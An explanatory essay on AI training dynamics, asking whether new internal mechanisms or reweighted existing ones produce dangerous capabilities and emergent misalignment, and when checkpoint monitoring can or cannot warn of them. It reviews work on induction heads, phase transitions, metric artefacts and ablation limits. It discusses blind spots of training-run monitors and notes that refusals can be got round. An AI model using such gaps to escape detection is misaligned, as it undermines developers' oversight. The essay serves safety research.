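# New mechanisms, reweighted mechanisms and early warning of dangerous capabilities during AI training

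## Why would the kind of change matter for monitoring a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In a language model, the weights start out random. The training algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, and computes a number, the loss, that is high when the prediction was poor. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process on more text. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview with the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, puts the number of these tweaks in the trillions. During training, the model develops internal structures that let it handle sentences it wasn't trained on.

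Nobody designs the mechanisms inside a neural network, so some researchers want to watch them form during training. A network can change by forming a new mechanism or by relying more on one it already has. One argument in AI safety holds that a new mechanism forms without warning, whereas growing reliance on an old one leaves signs that monitors can detect in time.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something grades them (human raters, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs), and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

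During training, developers periodically save a copy of all the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so they can ask it questions or examine its internals while training continues. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give outside researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

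The usual way to examine a checkpoint is behavioural evaluation, which means giving it a set of inputs and scoring its outputs. This is fast and treats the model as a black box. Watching the loss takes even less effort, but the loss is a poor guide to any one skill because it averages over everything in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how networks compute, that performance on a single task can jump while the overall loss keeps falling smoothly.

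### Looking inside a checkpoint

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and update the list layer by layer. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space they span, that correlates with a concept and affects the output when researchers strengthen or weaken it. A circuit is a group of such parts that do one job together. In the much-studied induction circuit, an attention head helps the model continue repeated text. If "A B C" occurred earlier and "A B" appears again, the head attends to the first occurrence and the model predicts C.

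A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but researchers need a causal test to show that the model uses it. In ablation, they delete a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. In patching, they copy activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

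Saphra thinks people trust such tests too much when they apply them only to the finished model. Shutting off a neuron may ruin the model's French just because that neuron interacts strongly with everything else. She also gave Quanta Magazine the example of image classifiers, which often develop neurons that respond to a single class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look necessary, but a structure like this can be a leftover from early training, and the network performs better when researchers prevent the neurons from forming.

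Here, a mechanism is a set of internal parts that together compute something and whose removal changes the behaviour they support. A mechanism is new at a checkpoint if causal tests find it there but not at earlier checkpoints, even if its parts are older. Reweighting is a change in how strongly or how often existing mechanisms determine the output. The two can look alike in the model's behaviour, so telling them apart takes causal tests at several checkpoints.

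### Dangerous capabilities and misaligned dispositions

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do. Knowing enough virology to help someone make a biological weapon is a dangerous capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a post on AE Studio's work with Anthropic, gives biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples of harm from otherwise legitimate knowledge. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with such harm, but Anthropic describes refusal in the post as a layer of behaviour on top of knowledge the model still has, so someone who gets round the refusal can get the virology.

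Emergent misalignment is a misaligned disposition that a model can acquire without learning any new skill. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, the model begins to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The usual measurements can miss this change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that loss on held-out examples tracks how well the model does the task and does not capture the decline in alignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) counts a checkpoint as dangerous only once its misalignment score exceeds 6 percent, so even a run that ends badly supplies safe checkpoints up to that point.

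The definitions allow both capabilities and dispositions to come from either new mechanisms or reweighting. Training might make a model dangerous by strengthening a skill that was already weakly present, and it might give a model a new tendency by forming a new mechanism.

### The argument

The case for caring which kind of change is under way has five premises.

1. People who monitor a training run judge where it is heading by extrapolation: they continue the trend that they measured at earlier checkpoints.
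2. A new mechanism has no earlier trend to continue.
3. So monitors see its onset only when it already works.
4. Reweighting acts on something that is already present.
5. So monitors can measure its growth before it dominates the model's behaviour.

If this holds, inspecting checkpoints protects a developer well against dangers that grow as training reweights existing mechanisms, but poorly against dangers that need a new mechanism.

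Suppose, as an invented example, that one mechanism pushes a model towards complying with harmful requests with strength $w$, the rest of the model pushes the other way with strength 5, and the chance that it complies is $1/(1+e^{5-w})$. Let $w$ start at 1 and rise by 1 every thousand training steps. The model then complies with 1.8 percent of harmful requests at the start, 4.7 percent after a thousand steps, then 12, 27 and, at step 4,000, 50 percent. A behavioural test with fifty prompts would find about one bad answer at the start and two or three at step 1,000, a difference that is hard to tell from noise. Someone who could measure $w$ directly would see it rise from 1 to 2 to 3 by step 2,000, and could extend that straight line to predict that compliance would reach 50 percent at step 4,000.

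Suppose instead that the mechanism does not exist until step 3,000 and reaches strength 6 within two hundred steps. The measurements of $w$ at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 are all zero, so a line fitted to them predicts zero at the next checkpoint. But at that checkpoint the model complies 73 percent of the time.

Each case in the example rests on convenient assumptions. In the reweighting case, the mechanism's strength grows linearly and somebody already knows which mechanism to measure. In the other case, nothing else inside the network changes before step 3,000. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave like this, and going through the premises shows how much each one leaves to experiment.

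People monitoring a training run don't have to extrapolate from trends. A developer might, for example, stop and investigate whenever the model's internals change quickly, without predicting where the trend leads. Whether monitors do extrapolate is a factual question, and so is what AI companies do with their checkpoints.

A new mechanism has no earlier trend in its measured causal effect, almost by definition, because it would not count as new if causal tests had found it earlier. The further claim that its onset can be detected only once it works assumes that nothing else relevant changed inside the network beforehand, such as a half-built component or a gradually growing pattern in the weights. That assumption is empirical and doubtful. Barez and colleagues stress that internal and behavioural changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt, and that a capability may appear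 suddenly although the machinery beneath it developed gradually. In such cases a new mechanism does have a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the capability and is tied to it, but it is hard to know what to measure.

Reweighting, by definition, acts on a mechanism that is already present. Whether monitors can measure that mechanism's growth early enough to give warning is an empirical question. The growth has to be slow compared with the gap between checkpoints, and some instrument has to detect it while the behaviour is still rare. Somebody also has to have singled out the mechanism in advance from all the harmless ones that are getting stronger, because a precursor gives no warning if nobody looks for it.

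### Where the argument comes from

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a July 2023 LessWrong post by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, proposed studying how a network's structure forms during training, whereas most work in mechanistic interpretability studies the finished network. The plan was to organise this research around phase transitions. In the loose sense that matters for monitoring, a phase transition is a short stretch of training in which a behaviour or an internal quantity changes much faster than before and after.

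Their reason for expecting transitions came from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory founded by Sumio Watanabe, which deals with models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory describes an idealised learner that considers all settings at once. After $n$ examples this learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of, roughly,

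$$F_n = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss in that region and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solutions there are. Take a simple solution with a higher loss and a complicated one with a lower loss. With few examples the complexity term can decide the matter, and the simple solution wins. But the loss term grows in proportion to $n$ while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm, so at some point the order flips and the learner's preference shifts abruptly to the complicated solution.

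The theory considers all settings of the weights at once, but a real training run follows a single path through them. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that transitions in such a run appear different from those in the theory, but conjectured that most of the observed ones are instances of the theoretical kind. The argument about monitoring doesn't depend on this conjecture, only on some important changes being sudden, whatever the cause.

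To improve safety, the four authors hoped to detect when a network's structure changes and trace the change to a subset of the weights, so that people running evaluations would know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous capability or misaligned values from forming, or abort the run.

In a comment under the post, johnswentworth gave the plainest argument for why forecasts fail at transitions. He thought the post had undersold its case. Between transitions, he argued, things change slowly, so anyone watching has plenty of warning and plenty of opportunity to extrapolate. At a transition "changes are sudden, extrapolation fails rapidly", so a safety team most needs to detect transitions. He called this a hand-wavy version of the argument. The worry has since become standard. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025)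 argues that a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is far harder to contain than one whose capabilities develop predictably. Barez and colleagues conclude that if a capability can appear after a little more training, behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

johnswentworth's comment is about how fast a change happens, while the five premises are about what kind of change it is. New mechanisms can form slowly. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in controlled settings in which many attention heads each developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp jump came from their combined effect. Fine-tuning could also strengthen an old mechanism within a few dozen steps, between one checkpoint and the next. The comment supports the numbered argument only if new mechanisms tend to arrive quickly and without warning and reweighting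 tends to be slow, and it gives no evidence for either assumption.

Another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked Murfet's group whether it expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet replied that performance in training and testing lags behind a transition, and that in the group's limited experience the learning coefficient had been an earlier sign that one was under way, for instance in a small model built to study how networks pack many features into few neurons. He did not know whether the sign came early enough to catch a structure when it starts to form. Detecting a transition before test scores change is useful, but less useful than forecasting one.

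The working hypothesis of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* is that enough of what a network learns arrives in transitions to make them a useful organising principle. The paper rejects the stronger claim that everything does. Its list of ways the programme could fail begins with the possibility that large structures such as induction heads form suddenly and almost everything else forms gradually. Another possibility is that transitions occur almost constantly in some part of the weights and nobody can sort the important ones from the rest. A monitor that detects transitions would miss the gradual changes in the first case and raise alarms almost constantly in the second. Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the paper and thought highly of the agenda, was not convinced that transitions should be central to it. She would have focused on explaining how networks generalise, with or without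 transitions.

The stronger claim about danger came three months later, in October 2023, in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a follow-up post on estimating the learning coefficient. The post said that detecting transitions matters because most of the risk lies in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities. A commenter asked why dangerous capabilities should show transitions at all. In experiments on small networks that learn to generalise long after memorising their training data, the generalising part seemed to him to gain weight continuously, and he could not say when it went from weakly weighted to "implemented". The reply conceded that not every dangerous capability need arise in a transition, but said that those that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them. It added that a part whose strength grows steadily need not have a steadily growing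 effect on the whole computation. It left open how far continuous strengthening and sudden transitions are rival accounts of the same events.

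## What separates a new mechanism from a reweighted one?

Whether a mechanism gained weight or came into existence sounds like a plain question of fact, but the answer depends partly on how one writes the network down. Suppose that a model's output on an input $x$ at training step $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$f_t(x) = w_1(t)\,m_1(x) + w_2(t)\,m_2(x) + \dots + w_k(t)\,m_k(x).$$

Each mechanism $m_i$ computes a fixed function of the input, and $w_i(t)$ is its strength at step $t$. In a model that predicts the next word, $m_1$ might favour words that are common everywhere, and $m_2$ might favour words that often follow the current one. Reweighting changes the strengths but not the functions. A new mechanism adds a new term, $w_{k+1}(t)\,m_{k+1}(x)$, to the sum.

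But a sceptic can include the extra term in the sum from the start, with a strength of zero. Training then raises that strength, and the supposedly new mechanism counts as a reweighted one. This works for any mechanism, so the formula alone can't distinguish the two kinds of change.

Causal tests can distinguish a new mechanism from a reweighted one, up to a point. While $w_{k+1}$ is zero, ablation can't reveal $m_{k+1}$, because removing it changes nothing. Once $w_{k+1}$ reaches 0.01, a sensitive enough test will find it. Whether a mechanism counts as new therefore depends on how sensitive the tests were and how far apart the checkpoints were. One laboratory may classify a mechanism as new when another, with more sensitive tests, would have detected it at an earlier checkpoint. This is tolerable for monitoring, since developers can only act on what their tests detect. Still, a claim that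 a mechanism is new is of little use without the name of the test and the smallest effect it could have detected.

A null result is also ambiguous, because ablation finds no effect whether the network contains nothing that computes $m_{k+1}$ or contains a complete, working $m_{k+1}$ whose output another part blocks.

The sum also leaves out composition. In a transformer, later layers read what earlier layers wrote, so one mechanism can take another's output as its input. A model might have $m_1$ and $m_2$ for a long time before it starts to pass the output of $m_1$ into $m_2$, which adds a term $v(t)\,m_2(m_1(x))$. Together, the two existing mechanisms then compute something that neither computed before.

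It helps, then, to distinguish three grades of change:

- **Reweighting:** existing mechanisms count for more or for less.
- **New combination:** parts that already did something useful start to work together, or take on a different job.
- **New parts:** a component starts to compute a function that nothing in the network computed before.

All the attention heads exist from the first step of training, with random weights, so a "new part" is an existing head that performs a new function. New combinations and new parts both count as new mechanisms, but only a new combination has ingredients that can be measured before it forms.

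### The induction head

The best-studied new mechanism in language models is the induction circuit. To continue the sequence A B C A B with C, the circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds to each position information about which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". The induction head, in the later layer, compares the current token, B, with that added information at every earlier position. It finds the match at C, attends there, and copies C to the output. The circuit works for any A, B and C, including random tokens that never occurred together in the training data.

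Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed the circuit through the training of 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. This difference was under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. After about 5 billion, it was roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed between those two points in training, and the loss curve showed a small bump there, the only place where it wasn't convex. In one-layer models, which cannot link two heads in sequence, the circuit never formed and in-context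 learning hardly developed.

How narrow the window appears depends on how often researchers save snapshots of the model. The small models in the study had 200 evenly spaced snapshots, enough for dozens to fall inside the transition. The larger ones had 14 or 15, at steps that doubled each time. If the number of tokens per step stayed constant, one snapshot fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so almost any growth between them would have looked like a jump. Olsson and colleagues warn that the shape of the curves is harder to judge for the large models.

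That two things happen in the same window doesn't show that one causes the other. To test this, they changed the architecture so that the circuit became easier to build. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the "smeared key" models, each head could blend the key at position $j$ with the key before it,

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

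where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend does the work of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than their ordinary counterparts. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in the finished model could only have shown that the model needs the head at that moment. Changing when the circuit can form is evidence that its formation brought the ability about.

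In small models without feed-forward layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. The team had ablations only for small models, so the experiment is weaker evidence about large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, whose activations encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They ablated each kind and found that performance on tasks given by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. This doesn't flatly contradict the 2022 result, because performance on such tasks and the loss difference between two positions are different measures. The 2022 paper also allowed that the mechanism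 behind a constant score might change during training.

Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change their function later, which makes them hard to place among the three grades. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This looks like a new combination, because an old part now performs a different function. But if most of the head's weights change along the way, little more than its place in the network may survive, and "new part" would be the better label. Choosing between the two labels would require knowing how much of the old computation the head still performs.

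### How gradual parts produce a sudden jump

The induction circuit forms quickly, even though gradient descent changes every weight by small amounts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why, using two-layer transformers with eight heads in the second layer. Each input showed two pictures of handwritten characters with labels, then another picture of one of the two characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels were random each time, so the network could only find the answer in the context. For a long time it reached 50 percent accuracy by choosing between the two labels shown. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, and induction heads appeared.

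The team then trained the network again while clamping parts of it, that is, holding some activations at the values a finished circuit would produce. When only the copying step was left to learn, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve. When only the matching step was left, the curve was also close to exponential. When they supplied only the first layer's work, the jump remained and was sharper, taking about 75,000 training iterations compared with 200,000 in the full network. They concluded that the jump comes from the interaction of three subcircuits that each develop smoothly: one passes on the previous token, one matches it and one copies the label.

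Suppose an ability depends on three subcircuits, each represented by one number, and its strength is the product $abc$, with a target of 1 and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then increases $a$ at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$, and $b$ and $c$ at the corresponding rates. If all three start at 0.1, each reaches 0.2 after about 5 units of time, when the product is still only 0.008. They reach 0.5 after about 8 units, when the product is 0.125, and 0.9 after 9.5 units, when it is 0.73. The ability spends half of this time below 1 percent of its target and does most of its growing in the last seventh. If $b$ and $c$ are instead held at 1 from the outset, $a$ grows fastest at the start, and the ability reaches 0.73 after just 1.2 units. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with lists of numbers in place of single ones.

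In these experiments, the ability depends on the product of steps within one circuit, each of which develops gradually. Barez and colleagues instead attribute the jump to the combined effect of many heads. The heads' contributions are additive. The strongest head alone reached 98 percent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it. But this can't explain the jump, because networks that the team trained with only one active second-layer head also jumped, though later.

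This also makes it harder to grade the induction circuit. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped lower the loss in some other way, perhaps through simple word patterns, but by the end they no longer did so directly. Heads that copy tokens also occur in one-layer language models, where induction is impossible. So the circuit probably includes some older parts. But its previous-token and matching steps seem to develop together, since neither is much use without the other, and that makes the circuit more than a new connection between two finished components.

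### Novelty and abruptness vary independently

A new mechanism can form gradually. In the clamping experiments, the copying step does so when the researchers supply the other steps. Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, is a less artificial example. The generalising circuit grows gradually before test accuracy jumps.

Reweighting can be abrupt. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one output and two inputs, which represented the colour of a cloud of dots and the direction in which it moved. Each input reached the output through a weight multiplied by a gate, and a penalty pushed the gates of useless inputs towards zero. At first only motion predicted the right answer. Later, without any signal that the task had changed, colour predicted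 it too, and more reliably. Some networks went on ignoring colour for a while and then suddenly began to use it. During the delay they had accumulated what the paper calls "silent knowledge" about colour, while the colour gate was still close to zero. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy over time and counted a switch as sudden only if the curve was steeper than any from a control group for which colour never became informative.

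I would count this as reweighting, because training had built the colour pathway before it had much effect. Ablating the pathway just before the switch would have changed hardly anything, so a monitor that relied only on ablation would have reported a new mechanism. Forcing the gate open might have shown that the pathway already worked.

One stretch of training can also involve both kinds of change. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies transformers that learn to predict random sequences from each sequence's own statistics. In the paper, a model first guesses uniformly, then relies on how often each token has occurred, and then switches rapidly to the correct rule, which counts pairs of tokens. The paper also reports evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one. When a new mechanism takes over from an old one, the old one loses weight, and a behavioural curve shows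 only the sum of the two changes.

| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Reweighted** | Candidate only: fine-tuning that slowly strengthens a disposition the model already had | The switch to colour in the gated networks of Löwe and colleagues |
| **New** | The copying step that Singh and colleagues isolated by clamping; the generalising circuit in grokking | The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues tracked in language models |

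The safety argument relies most on the top left cell, the only one without an established case. Emergent misalignment is an obvious candidate, but to place it there, researchers would need causal tests at successive checkpoints showing that the same mechanism operates before and after fine-tuning.

Developmental psychologists faced a similar problem with Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, objected that most stage models describe how behaviour changes with age without explaining it. John Flavell asked how uniform a child's level is across tasks, and suggested that it may be more uniform at the beginning and end of learning something than in the middle. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, took criteria for discontinuity from catastrophe theory, the mathematics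 of sudden changes that arise from gradual causes. Their criteria include spurts in development, test scores that cluster around two values, and increased variability. In neural networks, researchers can look for spurts across closely spaced checkpoints, and for clustering and variability across runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Brainerd's objection applies here too, since calling a jump a transition doesn't explain what caused it. The criteria also test only for abruptness, so the gated networks could meet them without forming any new mechanism.

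### What the available tests can prove

The most direct way to find out when a mechanism formed is to ablate it at every checkpoint, but this can fail when several heads do the same work. Singh and colleagues found that removing any one second-layer head other than the strongest hardly changed accuracy. But when they switched off all second-layer heads except one, several of these weaker heads could do much of the task alone. A team that ablates one head at a time could therefore overlook a new head for as long as others do the same work, and conclude that the mechanism formed later than it did.

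Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were not induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attributed this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more for the context to improve. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Someone who tracks a fixed set of heads would then report that one mechanism had disappeared and another had formed.

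Patching supplies a missing signal, so it can reveal a pathway that works but normally has little effect. Researchers can patch within each checkpoint and compare the effects over time. Copying activations from a later checkpoint into an earlier one is riskier, because the same information may lie along different directions in the two models. If the patch fails, the earlier model may lack the mechanism, or it may just encode the mechanism's input differently. If the patch succeeds, the earlier model can use the signal but may not be able to produce it.

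Another approach compares whole checkpoints without identifying individual components. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, changing the background hurts a model that relies on it to recognise animals, but not one that relies on shape. To compare two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, one measures the loss along the straight line between them, $(1-s)\theta_1 + s\theta_2$, as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. A loss barrier is a stretch where the loss rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues conjecture that if no reordering of the neurons removes the barrier, the two models use different mechanisms.

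In the weighted sum, if two checkpoints differ only in the strengths $w_i$, the outputs along the line between them are weighted averages of the outputs at its ends. A standard convex loss then can't rise above the same weighted average of the losses at the ends, so reweighting alone produces no barrier, and a barrier would mean that the functions $m_i$ had changed. Real networks multiply weights across layers, so this argument is suggestive but doesn't prove that the same holds for them.

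Lubana and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a simplified one-hidden-layer model and tested it on image classifiers. They marked training images with a small box whose position gave away the correct class, then fine-tuned the classifiers on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier and the classifiers still relied on the box, but with a large learning rate a barrier appeared and the reliance went away. In one comparison, 60 percent of the original training images had a box, and the team fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. The fine-tuned classifier got 76 percent of clean images right, but only 24 percent when the box pointed to a random class. When the box stayed in place and the picture behind it was swapped for a random one, the classifier still chose the box's class 83 percent of the time, so the old mechanism was almost intact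 despite the good performance on clean images.

The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two models share their mechanisms. The paper notes that any two solutions of a linear model can be connected without a barrier, however they make their predictions. Its definition of similarity also differs from the distinction between new and reweighted mechanisms. Two classifiers that both use shape and background, but in very different proportions, count as similar because both are sensitive to changes in either feature. If training reduces one classifier's reliance on background to exactly zero, the two count as dissimilar, although only the strength of a mechanism has changed. The experiments compare models already trained to a low loss, so it is unclear what a barrier between two checkpoints from the middle of pretraining would mean. Even where the conjecture holds, a mechanism that disappeared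 between two checkpoints would produce the same barrier as one that formed.

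## When does extrapolation from earlier checkpoints fail?

According to the argument about new mechanisms, scores on behavioural evaluations should stay flat until the mechanism works, then rise so fast that extrapolating from earlier scores would not have predicted it. Scores do follow this pattern in some training runs, but they can also follow it when the model improves steadily and the scoring rule hides the improvement.

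### Jumps that the scoring rule creates

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly above a certain size. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that these jumps are artefacts of discontinuous metrics, as Barez and colleagues summarise it. Exact-match accuracy, for example, gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so it can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

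If the answer to a question is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the exact-match score is $p^{10}$. The last column of the table gives the loss per token, $-\ln p$, which is a continuous score.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.11 |
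| 0.95 | 60% | 0.05 |

Per-token accuracy less than doubles from the first row to the last, while the exact-match score grows about six hundredfold. Suppose that three successive checkpoints have per-token accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. On a test of 200 questions, the expected number of exact matches is below one at each checkpoint, so a developer who tracks only that score will most likely see three zeros. Per-token accuracy, however, rises by 0.1 each time. Extending that trend by three more checkpoints gives 0.8, which predicts an exact-match score of $0.8^{10}$, the 11 percent in the table.

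In this example, the model's usefulness jumps even though nothing inside the model has to change abruptly. Someone who needs all ten steps of a procedure to be right gets almost nothing from the model when its per-step accuracy is 0.5, but gets a working answer more often than not at 0.95. Such a jump can be dangerous, but a developer who tracks a continuous score has warning of it.

A continuous score of this kind requires a reference answer whose probability the developer can track. That is easy for a question with one short answer but much harder for a task such as breaking into a computer network, where many different sequences of actions would succeed.

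### Jumps that remain on a continuous score

The choice of metric doesn't explain every sharp transition. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have also observed such transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs that started from different random weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, with eleven up to step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000.

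Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the repetition task, the prompt was a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without the 9, and the model had to supply the missing 9. The team counted the capability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Until then, that probability stayed very small, and it rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

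The timing of the jump varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The team found similar jumps in three more tasks: completing a word that occurred earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who is given something.

To find out what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that had the capability with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, the table of how strongly each position attends to the others. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with its later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered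 most of the missing performance. In the repetition task, two of these heads had spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier checkpoint. In the later one, one focused sharply on the previous token and the other on the token to copy, and the task needed both heads.

So the attention patterns were new, but the parts that turn them into an answer already worked. Copying attention patterns between checkpoints is also safer than copying activations, because a pattern refers only to positions in the text, which are the same in both models.

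A monitor could not have used this method for early warning, because the patterns come from a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet when the warning is needed. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to demonstrate the recovery, which makes a large recovery more likely. Some reassurance comes from the 410-million-parameter models, where the sets of heads for two different copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for randomly chosen sets.

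The probability of the correct token is a continuous score, but early growth can be hard to see in it too. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand leaves the probability very small, though it is halfway to certainty on a logarithmic scale. Tracking the logarithm might have revealed a trend. Two synthetic tasks in the same paper are less prone to this problem because their score is the loss, which is already logarithmic.

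In one of them, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model has to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. The team examined one drop closely and found that two attention heads had jointly learned which inputs determine one output. Models with different starting weights learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

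The other task gives some idea of when to expect a plateau. The model predicts how a row of coloured cells changes under a rule that depends only on each cell and its two neighbours. The rule is no more complicated for a long row than for a short one. Yet as the team lengthened the rows from 4 cells to 256, the loss curves went from smooth to abrupt, and at 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of help as before, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. This suggests extrapolation is least reliable for abilities that require finding a few relevant items in a long context. However, the synthetic tasks only involve fixed positions, and the language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and learned elementary skills.

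In the Pythia experiments, the jump came at different times for different prompts of the same task, which is why Baherwani and colleagues mostly worked with single prompts. An average over hundreds of prompts can therefore climb gradually even if performance on each prompt jumps. Monitors can then treat success on the first few prompts as a warning about the rest.

### Variation between training runs

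If the timing of a jump in capability depends on the random starting weights, a developer can't simply infer it from an earlier run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of many sizes, from hundreds of random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating models that had learned to add longer numbers from those that had not. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

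A developer who trains one model at each size draws one result from each of these distributions. If two successive results come from different clusters, the capability seems to jump at that size. If they come from the same cluster, the trend looks smooth. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced either pattern. The share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually with size. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where the first successful runs appeared. The probability of success therefore followed a trend that could be extrapolated, but measuring it takes many runs, which nobody can afford at the size of a frontier model.

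Training a language model from scratch many times costs too much, so the team also took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values. They then continued training the copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent, all the copies scored around the guessing level or better. The two clusters at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, so the accuracy threshold had not created them.

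The copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. A jump from 0 to 25 percent on such a test would therefore show that a model had learned the format, not that it had gained knowledge of the subject.

These results compare finished models, so they don't show how abruptly any one model learned. They matter for monitoring because a smaller or earlier run may learn a skill that the monitored run doesn't, or fail to learn one that the monitored run does.

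### Why the overall loss stays smooth

The training loss rarely shows any of these events. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) offers an explanation. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a model learns discrete units of ability, each possibly in a jump. Some units matter for more text than others, so the model learns them at different times, and the many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. One task in the Pythia experiments, continuing numbered lists, is a unit that Michaud's team had identified.

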